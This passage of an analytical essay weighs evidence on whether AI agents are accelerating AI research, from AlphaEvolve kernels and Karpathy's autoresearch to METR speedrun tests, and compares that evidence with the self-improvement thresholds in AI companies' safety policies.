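Kavukcuoglu was more cautious about what the agents can discover. The podcast's host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, compared current agents to climbers who are good at getting further up one mountain, and asked whether they could find a higher one. The move from recurrent neural networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was that kind of change. Kavukcuoglu thinks agents could find another but hasn't seen it happen. He also said nobody knows whether self-improvement will keep accelerating or run into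 diminishing returns.

In an October test that supports this caution, the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This result is early and uses only one technique for comparison. Models that can't yet invent such a technique may still be very useful to researchers who can, since most of the work in a lab is implementing and testing ideas.

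### An outside estimate of one lab's speed-up

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This estimate was the main reason the group sharply shortened its forecasts. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

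The estimate is a judgment by outside forecasters, not the result of a controlled trial. To estimate a lab's speed-up, a forecaster needs to compare its actual pace with the pace its people and chips would have achieved without AI. The forecaster has to assume the second pace, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In the invented lab with the straight trend, the index rose by 10 points, and people and chips supplied 120 units of research. Forecasters looking at that same chart could reach different conclusions. One who thinks the 10 points took 120 units will conclude that AI added nothing, one who thinks they took 150 will conclude that AI made research 1.25 times as fast, and one who thinks they took 180 will conclude that it made research 1.5 times as fast.

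Google DeepMind's finding doesn't refute the estimate, because AI could be accelerating research at one lab and not yet at another. Labs differ in how early they gave agents real responsibility and in how much of their work consists of tasks that agents do well. The forecasts for 2027 don't add support for the estimate, because they largely follow from it.

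## How much the isolated gains say about the pace of AI research

Estimating a whole lab's speed-up requires guessing how fast the lab would have moved without AI. The isolated gains can be measured with less guesswork, but each covers only a small part of a lab's work. The table compares the main ones. Its last row covers autoresearch, a March 2026 project in which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent to improve the training code of a small language model.

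| Case | Origin of the idea | Baseline | End-to-end effect | In use? | Without the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-center scheduling | People chose the function, AlphaEvolve wrote the formula | The function in production | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Yes | A similar gain months or years later |
| Gemini training kernel | AlphaEvolve rewrote a rule | Experts' rule | 1% less training time | Yes | Autotuning might have achieved part of it |
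| First TPU circuit | AlphaEvolve | Heavily optimized description | Probably none | Yes | Ordinary design tools found it too |
| AlphaChip layouts | People designed the method, AlphaChip placed the blocks | Disputed | Unknown | Yes | Other tools might have done as well |
| Meta's attention kernel on AMD chips | People knew the fix, the agent found where to apply it | A kernel that suited the chip badly | 25% more training throughput for a recommendation model | Probably | An engineer would probably have fixed it soon |
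| OpenAI's request splitting | Codex wrote the rules; unclear who saw the problem | A fixed rule in production | Over 20% faster token generation | Yes | Probably found, perhaps soon |
| Kernels for GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for such work | Unknown | 20% lower serving cost | Yes | Engineers would have done some of it |
| Draft model for GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol designed the experiments; guidance unknown | Unknown | Over 15% more efficient generation | Yes | Unknown |
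| Autoresearch | The agent, within Karpathy's instructions | Code tuned by hand | 11% less training time | In a small public project | Older tuning methods might have found part of it |

The percentages can't be meaningfully added up because they refer to different things, from Google's entire fleet to the cost of answering ChatGPT users. Only the Gemini kernel and autoresearch shortened the training of a language model. The last column is mostly informed guessing, except for the TPU circuit entry.

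### Why the same kinds of problem keep coming up

In every case, a computer could score the result, and each trial used few resources relative to the value of a success. All the systems except AlphaChip started from working code or a working design.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such problems suit AI. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, searched for solutions to 11 problems in computer systems, such as scheduling cloud jobs and spreading work across GPUs, mainly with an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve. No search took more than 12 hours or cost more than about $20, although people needed a few hours to a few days to set one up.

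The method worked best when the change was confined to a small piece of code, such as a load balancer. It also needed a reliable way to test which of two versions was better and whether both did the same job. That test had to be quick and use little compute, because a search may run it hundreds of times.

Many important problems don't meet these conditions. When many servers have to agree on shared data, changing one part of the protocol affects several others. Training across thousands of GPUs is too expensive to test repeatedly. If a test takes 12 hours, 300 tests in a row take 150 days. The team's clearest failure was in compressing a model's weights, which takes a lot of GPU time to test. The evolved method used about as much storage as the existing one but made the model's predictions 14.2% worse on a standard measure.

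These cases are a limited guide to AI research as a whole because some research ideas cost much more to test. A developer can time a kernel in seconds, but METR (2026) pointed out that learning how well a new training algorithm works on a frontier model may cost millions of dollars in computing. Tests on small models cost less, but some methods that help a small model don't help a large one.

The Berkeley team also surveyed 31 doctoral students in systems research. The students spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, the two stages that such a search automates. If both stages took no time, by Amdahl's law a project would take 58.4% as long as before, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would require help with the other stages, including choosing the problem, building the tests and writing up the results. Coding assistants already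 provide some of that help.

Soon after AlphaEvolve's release, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed it in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). Davis found the savings at Google impressive, though Google had published too little for a proper evaluation. But Davis called the range of problems the system could handle "remarkably narrow" and saw no evidence that it would be useful in science outside mathematics.

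Google's customers have since used AlphaEvolve in logistics and supply-chain planning, and it has spread to more industries than Davis's notes might have suggested. But each customer had to supply an evaluator, so Davis's point about the type of problem still holds, though there turned out to be many such problems.

### Training ideas in a change log

Autoresearch is closer to AI research than most of the other cases, because the agent could change how the model learns as well as how fast the code runs. The agent worked on nanochat, Karpathy's public project for training small language models. It could edit only one file of about 630 lines, which contained the model's design and the training procedure. After each edit, it trained a model for up to five minutes. If the model's error on unseen text fell, the agent kept the edit and built on it in the next experiment; otherwise, it undid the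 edit. Karpathy guided the search through a separate file of instructions.

*AutoKernel* reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a single GPU and found 20 improvements. It found them on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer one. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the improvements together cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

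The log lists every edit, including those that failed, with the error before and after it. Everyday research rarely leaves such a clear record. Garry's List reproduces part of the log of a smaller run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. One halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Others changed how fast various parts of the model learn, or how much of the earlier text some layers use. A search limited to making the same calculations run faster couldn't have found any of these.

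The log is still an imperfect measure of how much each change helps. The agent tested each change on top of the earlier ones, so the same change might have helped more or less in a different order. Short trials also favor changes that help early in training. Halving the batch size, for example, fits more updates to the model into five minutes, but that advantage could disappear in a longer run. The result on the larger model is better evidence because the changes still worked together on a model the agent hadn't used in its search.

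Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning models. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were far weaker than an agent. The smaller run's log partly supports the critics, since most of the changes it records are to numeric settings that an older tuning program could have varied. But in the main run, the agent found that one group of nanochat's parameters had no regularization, a standard way to keep learned numbers from growing too large. An older program would have tried adding it only if someone had listed it as an option.

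Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same in a related contest. Its agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records of human work to keep improving.

### How many days of progress is a 1% saving worth?

Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year, so that by the end of the year a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the resources. A 1% saving means that the developer needs 0.99 times the resources, which makes training 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as efficient. If efficiency grows steadily by a factor of *g* a year, the trend produces the same improvement in

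365 × ln(1.0101)/ln(*g*) days,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For *g* = 3 the answer is 3.3 days. It would take about 109 separate savings of 1% to match a year of the trend, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 109 times is about a third.

The answer depends on which trend is used. The tripling in the table comes from an example in Anthropic's safety policy. That example also assumes that developers use three times as much computing power each year. The two lower rates come from estimates of how much easier it has become to train a model like GPT-2.

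| Trend | Growth per year | 1% saving in days of progress | 1% savings that match a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less arithmetic for a GPT-2-level model | 1.65x | 7.3 | 50 |
| Lower cost of a GPT-2-level model | 2.5x | 4.0 | 91 |
| Training efficiency in Anthropic's example | 3x | 3.3 | 109 |
| Efficiency and computing power together in that example | 9x | 1.7 | 219 |

The first rate is the middle of the 1.6 to 1.7 range that METR (2026) cited in April from two analyses. It's based on counts of arithmetic operations, so it's a poor match for the Gemini kernel, which does essentially the same multiplications in less time. One of the two analyses also estimated the full speedup on fixed hardware, including the gains from faster kernels, at a factor of 707 since 2019, or about 2.5 per year.

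Karpathy's cost figures give the same rate. In a January 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 at the time of the comment. The fall reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods, so the two estimates measure somewhat different things. A factor of 2.5 a year is still probably the best available figure for comparison with a faster kernel. At that rate, the Gemini result amounts to about four days of progress. Both estimates concern a very small model, and the rate for a model like Gemini could be quite different.

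By the same conversion, autoresearch's 11% gain equals 46 days of progress, which is a lot for a two-day search. But nanochat was already improving much faster than the long-run trend, and the agent's contribution is less remarkable compared with that pace. Nanochat's training time had fallen from 3.04 hours at the end of January to 2.02 hours before the agent's improvements in March, which equals 163 days of progress in less than seven weeks. Many of the improvements up to January had come from a neighboring project, and a small project that can borrow ideas will often beat the trend for a while.

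### One-off gains and a faster pace

A developer that saves 1% moves ahead by four days and then continues at its old pace, so a year later it is still four days ahead. If its research were accelerating, the lead would keep growing.

To speed up progress, AI has to keep finding savings that people wouldn't have found. If it found ten extra savings of 1% every year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.76 a year instead of 2.5, a pace about 11% faster. If it found ten in one year and none afterward, the developer would gain 40 days and then return to its old pace.

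A list of isolated gains could miss much of AI's contribution. If everyday assistance made a lab's research just 10% faster, the lab would gain 36 days of progress every year, whereas the Gemini kernel produced a one-time gain of about four days. A 10% speed-up is also too small to show up clearly in an index of a lab's progress, so AI's largest contribution could be one that nobody has measured.

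### Why the gains may understate AI's effect

Some evidence suggests that everyday assistance has become much more important. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because agents often write more code than a person would for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

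METR notes that Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card estimated a productivity gain of about four times, while a METR survey found about two times. Both reports urge caution, and METR's trials showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. But even doubling researchers' output could matter far more than any isolated gain in this comparison, depending on how much of the extra output leads to better models.

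Companies also keep some of their best results secret, as Anthropic did with the advances that recently sped up its progress. They have particular reason to keep new training methods secret, because competitors could use them immediately. Published lists therefore probably underrepresent training results relative to infrastructure results.

Even the results of public contests can leave out some of AI's contribution. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. An agent called Station discovered that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, which human contributors had missed for months. A company might never report such a discovery as an AI achievement, even if it prevented weeks of misleading experiments.

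### Why they may overstate it

Companies choose which results to publish. In the AlphaEvolve white paper, Google DeepMind reported trying more than 50 mathematical problems and beating the best known answer on 13. Davis complained that the team had described only those 13, leaving out the rest "to avoid clutter", and hadn't said how many attempts or how much human work and computing the results took. The white paper doesn't even give the number of attempts to improve Google's infrastructure, so outsiders can't tell whether the Gemini kernel was one success out of three or one out of thirty.

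Failed searches don't reduce the benefit of the successful ones. If Google tried thirty kernels and improved one, that improvement still made Gemini's training 1% cheaper, before subtracting the cost of the failed searches. Reporting only the successes matters more when predicting whether future searches will work. A reader who sees only the one success will expect the next search to succeed too, although the chance might be one in thirty.

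Results are more informative when researchers report everything they tried. The Berkeley study lists a search that made things worse and one that only matched the existing method. In July, METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and tested their final programs again. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared on the second test. METR thought only about 70% of even the best models' contributions were good enough for the project to accept.

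People might also have found the same gains soon afterward. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the speedrun and estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of skilled work and costs around $2,500. This suggests that an agent's 1% gain on such a project may put it only a couple of working days ahead of a good engineer. At that rate, 109 such gains would take one person about 1,750 hours, or roughly a working year.

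Inside a large company, engineers are busier and experiments cost more, so people could take much longer to find a similar gain. But a company has more people searching and much more money at stake.

The conversion into days also counts every saving as progress. OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs would equal 89 days of progress at the 2.5x rate if it applied to training, but because it applies to serving, it may not represent any progress.

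### An early sign of wider automation?

Kernel optimization could be the first part of AI research to be automated because it's the easiest, with harder parts following as models improve. It could also be an exception. Toner and colleagues describe both views and warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement. People who expect a slowdown can argue that the automated tasks are unusually easy to define and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

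The speedrun supports each side to some extent. In April METR classified all 77 of the speedrun's records, which together had made training 31 times as fast. A factor of about 21 came from moderately difficult ideas and relatively simple ones, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting. Deeper ideas contributed another factor of about 1.5. An agent that never had a deep idea could therefore produce most of this kind of progress, at least while a project has known methods left to adopt.

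But the deeper ideas may matter more for other models. One of them, an improved training algorithm called Muon, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2, while many small adjustments probably help only the small model. AI agents shared credit with people for four of the 77 records, all based on shallow or moderate ideas. Four records are too few to show that agents can't have deeper ideas, and the ideas behind recent human records weren't very different.

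METR's July experiment is more informative because it compares costs. For each agent, METR estimated the budget above which hiring people improves the program more than running the agent does. For the best agents this was about $3,000, enough for people to improve the program by a little over 1%. Agents did well with small budgets but then ran out of ideas, while people could keep going. The setup probably wasted a lot of money on experiments, but METR doubts that a more efficient one would have changed the result much.

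The newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements where the older ones had found only noise. Both now have stronger successors. If the budget at which agents fall behind keeps rising on projects that no agent has already searched, that would be much better evidence of wider automation than another fast kernel.

Toner and colleagues suggest another useful figure, the share of a company's improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Ten AI improvements would be two-thirds of the total if the company made 15, but only 2% if it made 500. A list of AI successes doesn't include that total. The kind of improvement matters too, because agents that chose successful research directions would be doing work that people still mostly do.

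### What a list could show about the companies' thresholds

Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines its threshold for automated AI research in two ways, the first being that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. A list of optimizations is poor evidence for this, because nearly all of them are the work of engineers rather than scientists. Since the threshold requires full substitution, one important task that models keep failing at would be more informative than many more optimizations.

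The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, efficiency and computing power together normally grow 9-fold in a year, so at double the pace they would grow 81-fold. The additional factor of 9 equals 219 extra savings of 1% in a year, or about ten of 20%, and none of the published lists comes close to that total.

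A list could still help explain a doubling that other measurements had shown. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Faster improvement can therefore have causes other than automated research, and records of what AI contributed would help distinguish automated research from those other causes.

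Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough to meet this threshold. Anthropic reworded the policy in April because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean that it would be. If Kwa's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers may already be twice as productive while the company remains below its threshold.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High, the lower of two levels for AI self-improvement, if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. High describes everyday assistance, so a list of isolated gains would miss most of the relevant evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels show that a model can do some of an engineer's work, but not how much it helps the typical researcher.

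The higher level, Critical, requires either a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or a pace, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If efficiency normally triples in a year, moving five times as fast for a year would take more than 400 extra savings of 1%. A few major discoveries could have the same effect, but a list of gains could count toward this level only if it included such discoveries.

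The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define "superhuman" and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card without an outside evaluator. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could make a list of gains much more useful by checking the baselines and counting the failed searches. OpenAI may also change the framework's levels. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

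Google's framework has a level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress. A list of isolated gains could show that Google uses AI to improve its systems, but not that progress is faster as a result. Google already had AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula and training kernel in production when it found no significant acceleration for Gemini 4 Argon, so it evidently doesn't consider such gains enough to reach that level.
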